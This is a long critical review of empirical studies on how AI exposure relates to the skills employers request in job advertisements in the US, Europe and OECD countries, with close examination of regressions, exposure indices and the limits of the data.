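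The grouping of communication also changed between versions. The February 2025 version listed plain "communication" and plain "management" under working with others, but the current version puts plain "communication" in none of its groups. The paper's positive result for social skills therefore covers skills such as teamwork but leaves out communication, the skill that employers and researchers argue about most. This may partly explain why the research institute LISER (2026) found the opposite for social skills in advertisements from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg.

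### Inside AI roles

In the current version, five of the seven complementary skill groups, including analytical thinking and working with others, are more common in AI roles than in other roles. The exceptions are ethics and digital literacy. Employers probably leave out digital literacy because they assume applicants for AI roles already have it.

AI roles are about four percentage points more likely than other roles to ask for at least one complementary skill, after adjustment for education, experience and other features of the job. This is a smaller difference than the published figure suggests. In the February 2025 version, the regression for complementary skills gives AI roles a coefficient of 0.195, which Mäkelä and Stephany describe as a 22% higher likelihood. The model is a logistic regression, so the 22% is an increase in odds, not probability. Nearly 70% of non-AI advertisements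 already ask for a complementary skill, which gives odds of about 2.33 (0.7 to 0.3). Raising those odds by 22% gives 2.84, or a probability of about 74%.

The length of the advertisement matters as well. An advertisement counts as asking for complementary skills if it names at least one of the 71 on the list, and a longer advertisement has more chances to do so. If a share $p$ of all listed skills is complementary and an advertisement names $n$ skills at random, the chance that at least one is complementary is

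$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

In the February 2025 version, $p$ was 14.2% for non-AI roles. An advertisement with five skills would then have a 54% chance of qualifying and one with ten skills a 78% chance, although the mix of skills is the same in both.

In the appendix to the current version, Mäkelä and colleagues control for the number of skills in each advertisement, and the result for complementary skills turns negative. The February 2025 version had a similar control and its coefficient remained positive, so the sign seems to depend on details of the sample and the method. If AI roles really do need a wider range of skills, the control removes part of a true difference. But that difference would be that AI roles ask for more skills of every kind, which gives no reason to think that employers favour human skills in particular.

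The share of an advertisement's skills that are complementary depends less on length. In February 2025 this share was 17.8% for AI roles and 14.2% for others. Mäkelä and Stephany attribute only about 0.9 percentage points of the gap to the job being an AI role, which is a real but slight tilt towards complementary skills.

In the February 2025 regression, the odds that an advertisement mentions substitutable skills are 35% lower for AI roles than for other roles. The model controls for whether a job is knowledge work, but that category includes sales staff, nurses, teachers and office clerks as well as programmers, so the comparison group is very mixed. Advertisements for data scientists rarely mention filing, clerical work or customer service, and probably never did. A comparison with programmers who do not work on AI would be more informative.

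Comparing years reduces this problem a little, because lasting differences between occupations matter less. Between 2020 and 2023, the gap between AI roles and other roles widened for complementary skills. It narrowed for substitutable skills, because demand for them had less room to fall in AI roles and other employers were also asking for them less often. The widening fits the complementarity account, but it would also appear if the AI roles of 2023 were more senior or more technical than those of 2020.

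### Pay inside AI roles

If employers compete for people with a skill, they should offer them higher pay. In the current version of the paper by Mäkelä and colleagues, only resilience carries a clear salary premium in AI roles, about 5%. Their abstract describes "meaningful wage premiums" for complementary skills, particularly in managerial, sales or finance roles that involve AI. That summary is generous, because the other six skill groups show no clear premium.

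The earlier version has a bigger mismatch. Its abstract gives a premium of 5–10% for data scientists with resilience or ethics skills, while the body gives 4% for resilience and 8% for ethics. Across all AI roles, after controls, advertisements asking for a complementary skill offer 4.1% *less* than other AI roles, and those asking for a substitutable skill offer 8.2% less. Mäkelä and Stephany conclude in this version that they have no evidence of a wage premium for complementary skills overall.

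The premium for resilience is hard to interpret because the group contains phrases as different as "stress management", "intellectual curiosity" and "dynamic personality". Well-paying technology companies may simply use these phrases more often. The data also cover only advertised salaries, which can differ from what employers pay.

Employers ask for teamwork more often in AI roles, but it has no clear wage premium. The AI-role results are therefore only weak evidence that teamwork complements AI.

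### Other roles at the same companies

If AI raises the value of human skills, its effects should extend to jobs that don't require AI skills, such as marketing and legal roles at companies that employ AI specialists. Mäkelä and colleagues test this by comparing companies. In US companies with more AI roles, complementary skills appear more often in advertisements for non-AI roles (a coefficient of 0.075), and substitutable skills appear less often (−0.09).

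Customer service skills account for most of the fall. They are unusually common, appearing in more than a third of postings on Indeed. Companies with many AI specialists are likely to be software firms, banks or consultancies, which ask for customer service far less often than retail chains do, regardless of AI's effects. Chatbots may also have taken over some of the work, since answering routine customer questions is one of their most common uses in companies.

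The fall does not appear in Britain, or in Australia and New Zealand. Chatbots that answer customers in English should work equally well there, so if AI were the main cause, those countries should show at least a smaller fall. American companies may have adopted the technology earlier, but it seems at least as likely that the US result reflects which companies hire AI specialists. The abstract's claim that the trends "hold across geographies" is therefore true of the complementary half at most.

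The comparison also shows only that companies with more AI roles differ from companies with fewer, which Mäkelä and colleagues acknowledge may reflect lasting differences between firms. In an invented example, a software firm with 50 AI roles asks for problem solving and teamwork when it advertises for accountants, while a café chain with no AI roles asks for bookkeeping. The two would produce a positive coefficient even if neither had changed its advertisements in ten years. To show that hiring AI specialists changes what a company asks of everyone else, researchers would need to track the same company's advertisements from before it hired them.

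### The claim of 1.7 to 1

The February 2025 version made its case for other roles differently. Mäkelä and Stephany grouped advertisements by occupation, industry or region in each year, and estimated

$$\log C = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log T + \beta_2 \log A + \beta_3 \log S + \varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is the number of non-AI advertisements with a complementary skill, $T$ the number of all advertisements, $A$ the number of AI roles and $S$ the number of non-AI advertisements with a substitutable skill. A second regression swaps $C$ and $S$. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the percentage change in complementary advertisements when AI roles increase by 1%.

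For industries, $\beta_2$ was 0.054. Mäkelä and Stephany wrote that a doubling of AI roles is therefore associated with 5.4% more complementary advertisements, but in a model with logarithms on both sides, a doubling multiplies the outcome by $2^{0.054}$, an increase of 3.8%. The fall in substitutable advertisements was not statistically significant for industries or occupations, and the complementary effect was larger at both levels. For regions, the fall was significant, with substitutable advertisements down 5.8% and complementary ones up only 3.0%.

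They then converted the coefficients for occupations into numbers of jobs, using official data on vacancies.

| | Complementary roles gained per year | Substitutable roles lost per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 192,364 | 111,025 | 1.73 |
| All other occupations | 51,113 | 34,612 | 1.48 |
| Total | 243,477 | 145,637 | 1.67 |

Computing accounts for 79% of the complementary gain and has the highest ratio of complementary to substitution effects. Mäkelä and Stephany left it out of their chart of these results because AI roles in computing are difficult to separate from the roles around them. The ratio is also imprecise, because it rests on occupational coefficients of 0.028 for complementary skills and −0.024 for substitutable skills. The second has a p-value of 0.30, so the true substitution effect could be zero and the ratio could take almost any value.

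A deeper problem is that these figures don't measure jobs gained and lost. The regression holds the total number of advertisements constant, so $\beta_2$ can only describe a change in what advertisements say. If a company adds "teamwork" to an advertisement for an accountant, the calculation counts a new complementary role, although the company is hiring the same accountant as before. An advertisement that contains skills of both kinds can also count on both sides of the balance. Mäkelä and Stephany nevertheless treated the figures as numbers of jobs, added 189,753 new AI roles a year, and arrived at a net gain of 287,593 jobs a year, which the method can't support.

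In the current abstract, Mäkelä and colleagues no longer give a ratio or call the effect "clearly net positive". They refer to "potential spillover effects" and say that AI "may be transforming" skill requirements. The data now extend to 2024, and the evidence on other roles now includes a comparison of companies, in which the coefficient for substitutable skills is slightly larger than the one for complementary skills. The Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford still has the older abstract, with the 1.7 figure, on its page for the paper by Mäkelä and Stephany.

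### How far to trust job advertisements

Some weaknesses affect every study that uses job advertisements, and the best documented is incomplete coverage. Lightcast says that the number of openings it has captured since 2013 averages 99.1% of the number in the official US survey of job openings. But the totals can match even when the mix of industries is wrong, and Lightcast acknowledges that construction, food preparation, and arts and entertainment may be under-represented.

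The occupational mix of the advertisements is quite different from that of the workforce. Computing and mathematical jobs are 9.2% of the advertisements in the February 2025 data but 3.3% of US employment. Management is 10.5% against 6.8%, while education is 2.7% against 7.2% and food service 4.8% against 8.6%. Across all 22 occupational groups, about a fifth of the advertisements would have to move to another group for the two distributions to match. Some difference is expected, because occupations with high turnover advertise more often. But food service, which has high turnover and would be expected to be over-represented, has a share of advertisements little more than half its share of employment.

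The Washington State Employment Security Department reports a correlation of about 62% between the occupations in Lightcast's advertisements and those in official employment data for 2017–18, when Lightcast was still called Burning Glass. The OECD's *How well do online job postings match national sources* compared Lightcast's data with official vacancies in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, and found a considerably better match by region than by occupation or industry. This is a problem for skill studies, which depend mostly on occupation. Weak coverage distorts a comparison between two kinds of office job less than it distorts an estimate for the whole labour market, such as the net gain of 287,593 jobs.

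Many hires also happen without a lasting advertisement. Work Shift, a news outlet on education and work, cites research by Steven Davis and colleagues in which US workplaces with no vacancies at the end of one month made more than 40% of all hires in the next. The share of hires made without any advertisement must be lower, since a workplace can advertise a job and fill it within the same month. LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* describes a comparison by the economist Marissa Hashizume of 11.5 million expired US advertisements with 183.8 million job changes in 2025, or 16 job changes per advertisement. The collection includes only some online advertisements, and one advertisement can fill several positions, but most job changes clearly have no matching advertisement in it.

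Software then identifies the skills mentioned in the text. According to Work Shift, the companies that sell the data do not publish their error rates, so outside researchers can't tell how often the software misses a skill or finds one that isn't there. If the software improves or starts to recognise a new term, a skill can appear to gain importance even though employers have not changed what they write.

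Even when the skills in a job advertisement are identified correctly, they are only the skills the employer wants. An employer can easily add "excellent team player" and then hire someone who isn't one. Comparing requested skills with actual hires requires a link between each advertisement and the employer's staff records, which Jensen and Schneider (2026) have for Denmark in *Digital skill adoption and employment dynamics*. Mäkelä and colleagues' data have no such link, so they record what employers requested but not whom they hired.

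Much of the wording is also standard text that companies copy from one advertisement to the next. If this text stays the same, it largely cancels out in comparisons over time, but it can distort comparisons between companies. If a large employer's template mentions collaboration and adaptability, every job there will seem to need both, from data scientist to receptionist. Companies with many AI roles are presumably often large and use such templates, so the templates alone could produce a positive link between a company's AI roles and its demand for these skills.

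AI-written advertisements may also weaken the comparison over time. When a recruiter asks a chatbot for a draft, it may well mention problem solving and collaboration even if the manager did not ask for them. If companies that hire AI specialists are also quicker to write their advertisements this way, complementary skills would become more common in the advertisements of the same companies where the theory predicts an increase. The size of this effect is unclear. It was probably small for most of 2018–2024, since most of that period came before ChatGPT, but it will be harder to ignore in studies that use advertisements from 2025 onwards.

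## Job advertisements in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, 2018–2023

In *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026) used 75 million advertisements across all occupations, not just AI specialists, to test whether skill requirements changed more where AI could do more of the work. They found growing demand for technical skills and, within exposed occupations, shrinking demand for social skills. Mäkelä and colleagues had found that social skills gained importance, though their measure left out plain "communication". The European result on social skills is less secure than the one on technical skills, because it may depend on how researchers measure exposure, and an earlier version of the study suggested the opposite.

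### From raw text to eight groups

The advertisements again come from Lightcast, which collected them from more than 300 websites between September 2018 and December 2023. Feimi and colleagues weighted them to match the mix of actual hires in the EU's Labour Force Survey, which should offset some of the uneven coverage that affects all such data. But the weights can't correct for differences within an occupation, such as those between large firms that advertise online and small firms that hire by word of mouth.

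Feimi and colleagues used Mistral's language model Mixtral to extract skills from the text of each advertisement, translate them into English and merge near-duplicates, which left 4 million distinct skills. They then labelled 526 of these by hand and trained a small neural network on the labels to sort the rest into eight groups. The last two columns of the table give the growth in demand over the whole period and the change that they attribute to AI.

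| Group | Examples | Share of advertisements, 2018–2023 average | Growth in demand, 2018–2023 | Estimated effect of AI per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Machine learning, computer vision | 2% | +29% | +13.2% |
| Prediction | Sales forecasting, credit scoring | 4% | +21% | +8.6% |
| Data | SQL, dashboards | 28% | +16% | +2.5% |
| Judgment | Assessing impact | 28% | +17% | No clear change |
| Decision-making | Weighing trade-offs | 59% | +13% | No clear change |
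| Leadership | Motivating teams | 35% | +10% | No clear change |
| Social | Communication, teamwork, negotiation | 87% | +8% | About −2.5% |
| Other | Everything else | – | – | – |

The skills that Mixtral extracted matched those of human annotators in about 85% of cases. Most commercial skill data come without such a figure. A classifier then sorted the skills into groups, which introduced errors of its own. LuxProvide's *How AI Is Redefining Competencies in Europe's Labour Market* (2025) reports that the classifier was right more than 85% of the time. LuxProvide is the company whose supercomputer the researchers used, and its account covers an earlier version of the study. The accuracy is respectable for 526 examples, but that is only one example for every 7,600 skills, or about 66 examples per group.

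Errors matter most for the rarest groups. If the software wrongly found an AI skill in one of every hundred advertisements that don't require one, those mistakes would make up about half of the 2% that seem to require AI. The published figure for agriculture in Luxembourg in 2023 looks odd, since 49% of advertisements listed at least one AI, data or prediction skill, slightly more than in business services (47%). Luxembourg has few farming vacancies, and some may be office jobs, but the classifier may also count ordinary record-keeping as a data skill. Such errors matter less in comparisons over time, unless they become more common as employers adopt new vocabulary.

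### Growth in every group

Demand for all seven named groups grew, and the average number of groups per advertisement rose by 7.3%. Demand for AI skills grew fastest, by 29%, but from only about 2% of advertisements, so the increase was roughly half a percentage point. An 8% rise from the 87% of advertisements that ask for social skills would be about seven percentage points.

Feimi and colleagues read the general rise as employers asking for a wider mix of competencies, but longer advertisements would produce the same pattern. The growth figures alone can't show AI's effect, because they also reflect the pandemic, the spread of remote work and changes in how recruiters write advertisements. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers needed to know which occupations AI could affect most, and when.

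### An exposure index that marks down social work

They took their exposure scores from an index that Engberg, Görg and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AI Unboxed and Jobs*. The index changes every year. Engberg and colleagues divided AI into nine areas, such as translation, image recognition and strategy games, and measured each area's yearly progress since 2010 by the best results on standard tests. They used 140 tests, according to *DAIOE*, the website for the index. They rescaled the results so that, for example, halving an error rate from 40% to 20% counts as the same progress as halving it from 4% to 2%.

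They then linked the nine areas to O\*NET's 52 abilities, using a grid in which four computer scientists had rated how relevant each area is to each ability. For occupation $o$ in year $t$, the raw score is

$$w_{o,t} = \sum_j a_{o,j} \sum_i x_{i,j} \, y_{i,t},$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the progress in area $i$ that year, $x_{i,j}$ is the area's relevance to ability $j$, and $a_{o,j}$ is the weight of that ability in the occupation (importance times level, scaled so that the weights add up to one). An occupation's exposure rises fastest when AI improves at the abilities it uses most.

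The 52 abilities contain little about dealing with people, so Engberg and colleagues added a score $s_o$ based on six O\*NET social skills, such as persuasion and instructing. It reaches 1 for the most social occupation. They assumed that AI would have more trouble replacing social work, and reduced the exposure of social occupations accordingly:

$$E_{o,t} = \left( w_{o,t} \times \frac{3 - s_o}{\max_o (3 - s_o)} \right)^2 .$$

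The index is the sum of the yearly values of $E$. For the most social occupation, the fraction multiplies the raw score by 0.69. The formula then squares the result, so this occupation has less than half the yearly exposure of the least social one (0.69² is about 0.48), even if AI has advanced equally on the abilities that both use.

Engberg and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to clergy, chief executives and counselling psychologists, whose clients and staff will probably still want a human being. That seems fair for those jobs, but it causes trouble in a study of social skills because the assumption makes exposure rise more slowly in social occupations. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to AI, advertisements for counsellors mention more and more social skills while those for proofreaders stay the same. Exposure rises faster for proofreaders, so a regression would show a negative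 association between exposure and mentions of social skills, which a researcher could easily mistake for an effect of AI.

Engberg and colleagues found that, with cognitive and physical abilities held constant, more social occupations are less exposed on their own index but more exposed on the 2021 score by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Cantarella and colleagues' benchmark score for US occupations also ranks oral comprehension and active listening among the most exposed capabilities, whereas Feimi and colleagues rank social and leadership skills as the least exposed. Repeating the European analysis with the 2021 score would show how much of the fall in social skills comes from the discount.

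### Using earlier research to separate cause from effect

Exposure might also result from demand, a problem that Cantarella and colleagues addressed in the US data by using importance ratings from before AI. To rule it out, Feimi and colleagues linked each occupation's exposure to earlier computer science research, using 10 million publications in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of scientific work. Papers published years ago can't be a response to this year's hiring. If those papers predict which occupations AI later reached, researchers can use only the predicted part of exposure, leaving out any part that might reflect employers' plans. Economists call this approach an instrumental variable.

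The approach deals well with reverse causation, which was probably a modest risk anyway, since AI progress is worldwide and hiring in four European countries can have had little influence on it. Common causes are a bigger worry. The occupations closest to computer science research are mostly office and technical jobs, which also changed for other reasons after 2018. Many moved to remote work in 2020, and many firms hired heavily for them in the recovery that followed. Old publications would point to the same occupations whether AI or remote work had changed the advertisements. Comparing trends from before AI's recent progress would help separate the two explanations, but the data begin only in September 2018.

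### What AI did within occupations, by this estimate

Feimi and colleagues compared advertisements within the same detailed occupation. A one-unit change in the exposure index has no particular meaning, so they report each result as the effect of the average yearly rise in exposure, as a percentage of average demand for that skill. The effect would be twice as large in occupations whose exposure rose twice as fast.

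Because the percentages have such different bases, they are easier to compare as numbers of advertisements. About 20 in every 1,000 advertisements list AI skills, and a rise of 13.2% adds between two and three more. Prediction skills gain about three and data skills seven. Social skills lose about 22, more than the three technical groups gain together. The percentage rise for AI skills is five times the percentage fall for social skills, but the fall affects far more advertisements.

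The measure of social skills also appears to record only whether an advertisement contains any skill from the group, so one that once listed communication, teamwork, negotiation and empathy still counts if it now lists only teamwork. A fall in the share means that a smaller proportion of advertisements mention any social skill. Employers may have cut back on social skills more widely than the figure shows, or they may only have dropped a stock phrase.

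Judgment, decision-making and leadership show no clear change on their own, but they appear more often alongside the technical groups. The average yearly rise in exposure makes this combination 3.6% more common. Feimi and colleagues take this to mean that firms want people who can use analytical tools and judge the results. That's plausible, but analysts who build forecasts needed judgment before AI too, so employers who advertise for more of them will produce more advertisements that ask for both kinds of skill.

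From these results, they conclude that AI narrows the skill mix within jobs around a technical core. Cantarella and colleagues reported a similar loss of breadth in exposed US occupations. The published figures imply a rather small narrowing. The gains and losses above add up to about nine fewer mentions of a skill group per 1,000 advertisements a year. Since the average advertisement names about 2.4 of the seven groups, that is a fall of roughly 0.4% a year. Small changes in judgment, decision-making or leadership, which are counted as zero here, could cancel it.

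### The earlier version

In the version that LuxProvide described in July 2025, the same four economists used 33 million advertisements from 2018 to 2022. They measured exposure by the number of questions about AI on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, linked to the skills that each occupation uses. More exposed jobs had *greater* demand for social abilities. They also had a more diverse mix of skills, as measured by the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each skill group's share and is lower when the mix is wider. An occupation with its skills split evenly between two groups scores 0.5, and one with its skills split evenly among four scores 0.25.

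The 2026 brief reverses both results. It adds a year of data, has more than twice as many advertisements and uses a different exposure index, any of which might explain the reversal. The two versions may also measure different things. LuxProvide's examples compare occupations with one another (professionals are 16.3 percentage points more likely to need decision-making skills than sales and marketing staff), while the 2026 estimates compare advertisements within an occupation. Exposed occupations could well require more social skills than others, even if they require fewer than they used to.

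That would make the two versions compatible, but Feimi and colleagues don't discuss the reversal in the brief. They list the full paper, *Skill Demand in the Age of AI*, only as an unpublished manuscript. Until they publish the regressions with both exposure measures side by side, the result for social skills deserves less confidence than the results for AI and prediction skills, which grew in both versions.

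### A falling share of a rising total

According to the 2026 results, AI reduces the importance of social skills in exposed occupations by about 2.5% a year, yet demand for these skills grew by 8%. Feimi and colleagues explain the difference by growth in the number of advertisements. They estimate that the average rise in exposure increased advertisements in exposed occupations by 9% a year relative to less exposed ones.

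Take an occupation with 1,000 advertisements, of which 870 ask for social skills. A year later there are 1,090 advertisements, and the share that asks for social skills has fallen by 2.5%, from 87% to 84.8%. About 925 advertisements now ask for them. With advertisements in place of jobs, the formula for total demand splits the gain of 55 like this:

$$\Delta D = \underbrace{1{,}045 \times (-0.02175)}_{-22.7} + \underbrace{0.859 \times 90}_{+77.3} = 54.6 .$$

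The first term, the within-occupation change, is negative because each advertisement is less likely to mention social skills. The second term comes from the occupation's growth, which adds more than three times as many mentions as the first term removes. Any growth above about 2.6% would keep the total number of mentions from falling. The number of advertisements that don't mention social skills also rises, from 130 to 165, so a jobseeker who dislikes client meetings would have more to choose from.

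Feimi and colleagues estimated the effects on the skill mix and on the number of advertisements separately. This illustration applies both estimates to one occupation, but there may be no real occupation that followed both.

A general trend can also reconcile the two findings. Estimates of this kind normally compare occupations where exposure rose quickly with those where it rose slowly, so they leave out any change common to all occupations. If the share of advertisements asking for social skills goes from 85% to 86% in an exposed occupation and from 85% to 90% in a less exposed one, the estimated effect of exposure is negative even though the share rose in both.

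The size of the general trend needed to offset the AI effect depends on whether the 8% growth in social skills refers to the number of advertisements asking for them or the share, which Feimi and colleagues don't specify. If it refers to the share, social skills went from about 84% of advertisements in 2018 to about 90% in 2023. Adding back an AI effect of 2.2 percentage points a year for five years gives 101%, which is impossible. So either the 8% refers to the number of advertisements, or the yearly effect describes a gap between more and less exposed occupations and can't be used to work out what would have happened without AI. The second possibility would also weaken the claim that AI reduced demand for social skills rather than slowing its growth.

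### Reshaping or replacing

Feimi and colleagues conclude that AI is mostly changing what jobs consist of, not eliminating them, and they recommend retraining people within their current occupations. LISER, their institute, describes this on its website as a change in the skill mix of vacancies, "not their number". That description is hard to reconcile with a 9% annual increase in advertisements, which would compound to 54% over five years. An effect that large would be one of the study's most important findings, and it needs more scrutiny than the change in skill mix.

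More advertisements need not mean more jobs. A company with 1,000 clerks, 100 of whom leave every year, must fill 100 posts a year to keep its workforce the same size. If 109 leave, it advertises 9% more posts but still employs 1,000 clerks. In the example above, the number of jobs that need social skills would then have fallen from 870 to 848 per 1,000, even though mentions of those skills in advertisements rose. The gap between advertisements and jobs also widens when employers move recruitment online or advertise the same vacancy for longer.

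Engberg and colleagues studied headcounts in Denmark, Portugal and Sweden by applying their index to official records of firms and workers. They found no systematic change in total employment at more exposed firms, but these firms did shift towards highly skilled office staff and away from low-skilled clerical staff. In Feimi and colleagues' data, clerical support workers are among the most exposed groups, so a rise in advertisements for exposed occupations as a whole could hide a fall in clerical jobs.

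Like other exposure scores, the index doesn't measure how many firms use AI. Only about 10% of Swedish firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2021, compared with 17% in Portugal and 24% in Denmark, according to the Eurostat survey Engberg and colleagues cite. If use was similarly limited in the four countries Feimi and colleagues studied, AI seems unlikely to have added 9% to advertisements every year across the exposed occupations. The hiring boom after the pandemic seems a more likely cause of much of that increase.

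The study's other main limitation is the period it covers. Only the last 13 of its 64 months fall after ChatGPT's release, and firms needed time to bring such tools into daily work. The estimate therefore mostly reflects earlier AI, which was good at classifying images and predicting sales, and provides little evidence about tools that write reports and code.

*Generative AI and the Changing Demand for Skills* (Maurin, 2026) reports less encouraging results from French administrative records of job postings, applications and hires. Postings and hires for IT specialists and for office jobs where IT skills were common fell relative to occupations that needed no such skills before ChatGPT. Most of the fall came after professional AI tools spread in late 2023, when the European advertisement data end. Fewer of the remaining postings listed IT skills, posted wages did not rise, and each posting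 drew more applicants, who tended to be younger and less educated than before.

IT skills differ from Feimi and colleagues' data and prediction groups, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But Maurin also observed hires, which moved in the same direction as the postings, and this is stronger evidence of a fall in demand for these workers than advertisements alone. *Disruption or Augmentation?* (Binelli, Luca and colleagues, 2026) also found a decline where the European brief found growth. After generative AI became available, the share of advertisements for AI jobs fell in occupations exposed to ChatGPT relative to other occupations.

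Chopard, Cotet and colleagues at the French Treasury judge in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted it. As of June 2026, Feimi and colleagues were extending their data to 2025. The two additional years would triple the number of months of data after ChatGPT's release and include the period in which Maurin found French postings falling.

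## The same employers followed over time: OECD workplaces and Chinese firms

The European study compares advertisements within an occupation, but the employers behind them can differ from year to year. If banks hire most of the accountants in one year and small firms hire most of them in the next, the skills listed for accountants will change even if no employer wants anything new. Following the same employers over time avoids this problem. In the two broadest studies that do so, one of workplaces in ten rich countries and one of Chinese firms, demand for skills such as problem solving grew more slowly where AI could do more of the work, or these skills made up a smaller share of what employers asked for. These results give little support to the popular idea that AI raises demand for problem solving.

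### What this comparison removes

A software firm may always ask for problem solving more often than a café chain does, as in the earlier example, but neither shows any change when compared with its own past. In symbols, the share of employer $e$'s advertisements that ask for a skill in year $t$ is

$$y_{e,t} = \alpha_e + \delta_t + \beta A_{e,t} + u_{e,t},$$

where $\alpha_e$ stands for the employer's lasting features, $\delta_t$ for whatever affects all employers that year, $A_{e,t}$ for exposure to AI and $u_{e,t}$ for everything else. Subtracting an earlier year from a later one gives

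$$\Delta y_e = \Delta\delta + \beta\,\Delta A_e + \Delta u_e .$$

Comparing each employer with itself over time removes its lasting features, which answers the main objection to Mäkelä and colleagues' comparison of companies. But $\Delta u_e$ remains, and it covers anything else that changed at that employer in the same years, such as an insurer closing its call centre or sending its staff home in 2020. If such changes were more common at employers with many office jobs, which are also the most exposed to AI, the estimate of $\beta$ will include their effects. The method also leaves out employers that did not exist at the start, including any that AI made possible.

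### Ten countries up to 2022

Green (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market*, used Lightcast job advertisements from ten members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For Canada, Britain and the United States, Green compared 2012–13 with 2021–22. For Austria, Belgium, Czechia, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, the comparison starts in 2018–19. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of the period, so the results concern earlier kinds of AI. Green removed advertisements that asked for AI skills to study people who may work alongside AI without building it.

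The exposure score comes from Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) and is based on AI's progress between 2010 and 2015. Across occupations, it has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Budget analysts are among the five most exposed occupations (1.50), and dancers are the least exposed (−2.67). Green calls an occupation highly exposed if it scores at least one standard deviation above the average. These occupations account for about a third of advertisements.

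The table shows the share of advertisements that name at least one skill from each group. The last column, from the comparison of workplaces, shows the change associated with one standard deviation more exposure.

| Skill group | Highly exposed occupations, start to end | Rise in these occupations (points) | Change in low-exposure occupations (points) | Workplace estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
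| Management, including budgeting | 66.6% to 71.7% | 5.0 | 3.8 | −3.5 |
| Business, including clerical work and sales | 61.8% to 67.3% | 5.5 | 3.8 | −3.5 |
| Emotional, such as self-motivation | 54.7% to 62.8% | 8.0 | 8.4 | −1.5 |
| Social, such as teamwork and negotiation | 52.5% to 59.1% | 6.5 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| Digital | 49.9% to 57.5% | 7.6 | 8.7 | −3.2 |
| Cognitive, including problem solving | 45.2% to 52.8% | 7.6 | 9.4 | −3.2 |
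| Communication, such as writing and speaking | 29.0% to 31.3% | 2.3 | −1.3 | −0.8 |

The OECD's policy brief on the study, *How is AI changing the way workers perform their jobs*, reports that in highly exposed occupations the share of advertisements asking for emotional, digital and social skills rose by about 15%, and the share asking for business and management skills by about 8%. These are percentages of the starting share, so a rise from 54.7% to 62.8% of advertisements counts as 15%. The same calculation gives about 12% for social skills, rather than 15%.

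Emotional, digital and cognitive skills rose at least as much in the occupations least exposed to AI, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason for those increases. Green writes that the rises in low-exposure occupations were about half as large, but the figures in the appendix don't support this. Social skills, however, rose 6.5 points in highly exposed occupations and 1.7 points in the others. This resembles the older trend that Deming found and may be a continuation of it.

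### The same skills, workplace by workplace

To get closer to the effect of AI, Green followed about 1.2 million workplaces. The data contain no street addresses, so a workplace here means all the advertisements from one employer name in one large region, such as a US state. A supermarket chain with a hundred shops in Texas counts as one workplace. Its exposure is the average for the jobs it advertised at the start,

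$$A_e = \sum_o s_{o,e}\, A_o ,$$

where $s_{o,e}$ is the share of its advertisements that were for occupation $o$ and $A_o$ is that occupation's score. A builder that placed eight advertisements for steel fixers (−1.97) and two for budget analysts (1.50) has an exposure of 0.8 × (−1.97) + 0.2 × 1.50, or −1.28. Green then tested whether skill requirements changed differently at more exposed workplaces, compared with others in the same region, industry and size band. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between a nail salon and a law office staffed mostly by secretaries and clerks.

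The estimates are negative for all the groups in the table. The brief summarises this as a fall in demand at the most exposed workplaces, but the estimates are differences between workplaces, so a negative one can also mean that demand rose more slowly. Across the whole workplace sample, the share of advertisements asking for cognitive skills rose by 8.0 points. If that was the change at a workplace of average exposure, the share rose by about 4.8 points at a workplace one standard deviation more exposed. It fell only at workplaces more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which are probably few. The share asking for management skills rose by 4.6 points across the sample. On the same assumption, it fell at workplaces more than about 1.3 standard deviations above the average, so an outright fall is more plausible.

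The two comparisons therefore differ mainly because they measure different things. Employers asked for more of nearly everything, both in exposed occupations and elsewhere. Among otherwise similar workplaces, the increase was smaller where more of the jobs were exposed. The brief describes this effect as small, about one fewer advertisement per workplace out of an average of 20. That figure is rounded up from 0.7, which is 3.5% of 20.

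Part of the effect could also come from a change in which jobs a workplace advertises. Green found that more exposed workplaces later placed roughly 20% fewer advertisements for highly exposed occupations and roughly 20% more for low-exposure ones. A firm that advertises for fewer office managers and more forklift drivers will mention budgeting less often, even if every office manager still needs it. When Green repeated the estimate using only advertisements for highly exposed occupations, the falls for management, business, digital and cognitive skills were still between 2.8 and 4.0 points, and the fall for social skills grew from 0.8 to 2.6. The change in job mix therefore can't explain the whole effect.

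Chance is harder to rule out. A hotel that hires equally for office and kitchen jobs might place four advertisements in each period and, by chance, have three for the office in the first period and two in the second. It would look highly exposed at the start, and its demand for office skills would seem to drop, although nothing about the hotel had changed. A hotel that happened to start with three kitchen advertisements would show the reverse. Together they would produce a negative link between exposure and office skills and a shift in hiring towards low-exposure jobs, which is the pattern Green found. Giving more weight to workplaces with more advertisements, as Green did, reduces this problem, and so does the check within exposed occupations, but neither seems to remove it.

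Green also kept workplaces that had stopped advertising by the end of the period and set their share for every skill to zero. A closed law office where 80% of advertisements had asked for management skills therefore contributes a fall of 80 percentage points, and a closed nail salon where 20% had asked for them contributes a fall of 20. Green reports that the results hold without these workplaces.

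### The American study behind the method

Green took the design from *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), in which Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo applied it to US job advertisements. Lightcast's data don't record whether a workplace uses AI, so they used AI exposure scores instead. They tried several and relied mainly on the one by Felten, Raj and Seamans, because it best predicted which workplaces advertised for AI specialists.

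They found that after adopting AI, firms placed fewer advertisements for workers without AI skills, and the skills listed in the remaining advertisements for exposed occupations changed more, according to the summary in *AI adoption and firm demand for workers and skills* (Mason, Chen and Evans, 2025). Green reports that the largest changes were in information technology, finance, business and analysis, but finds the results hard to interpret because they rest on one aggregate measure of skill change, reported separately for increases and decreases.

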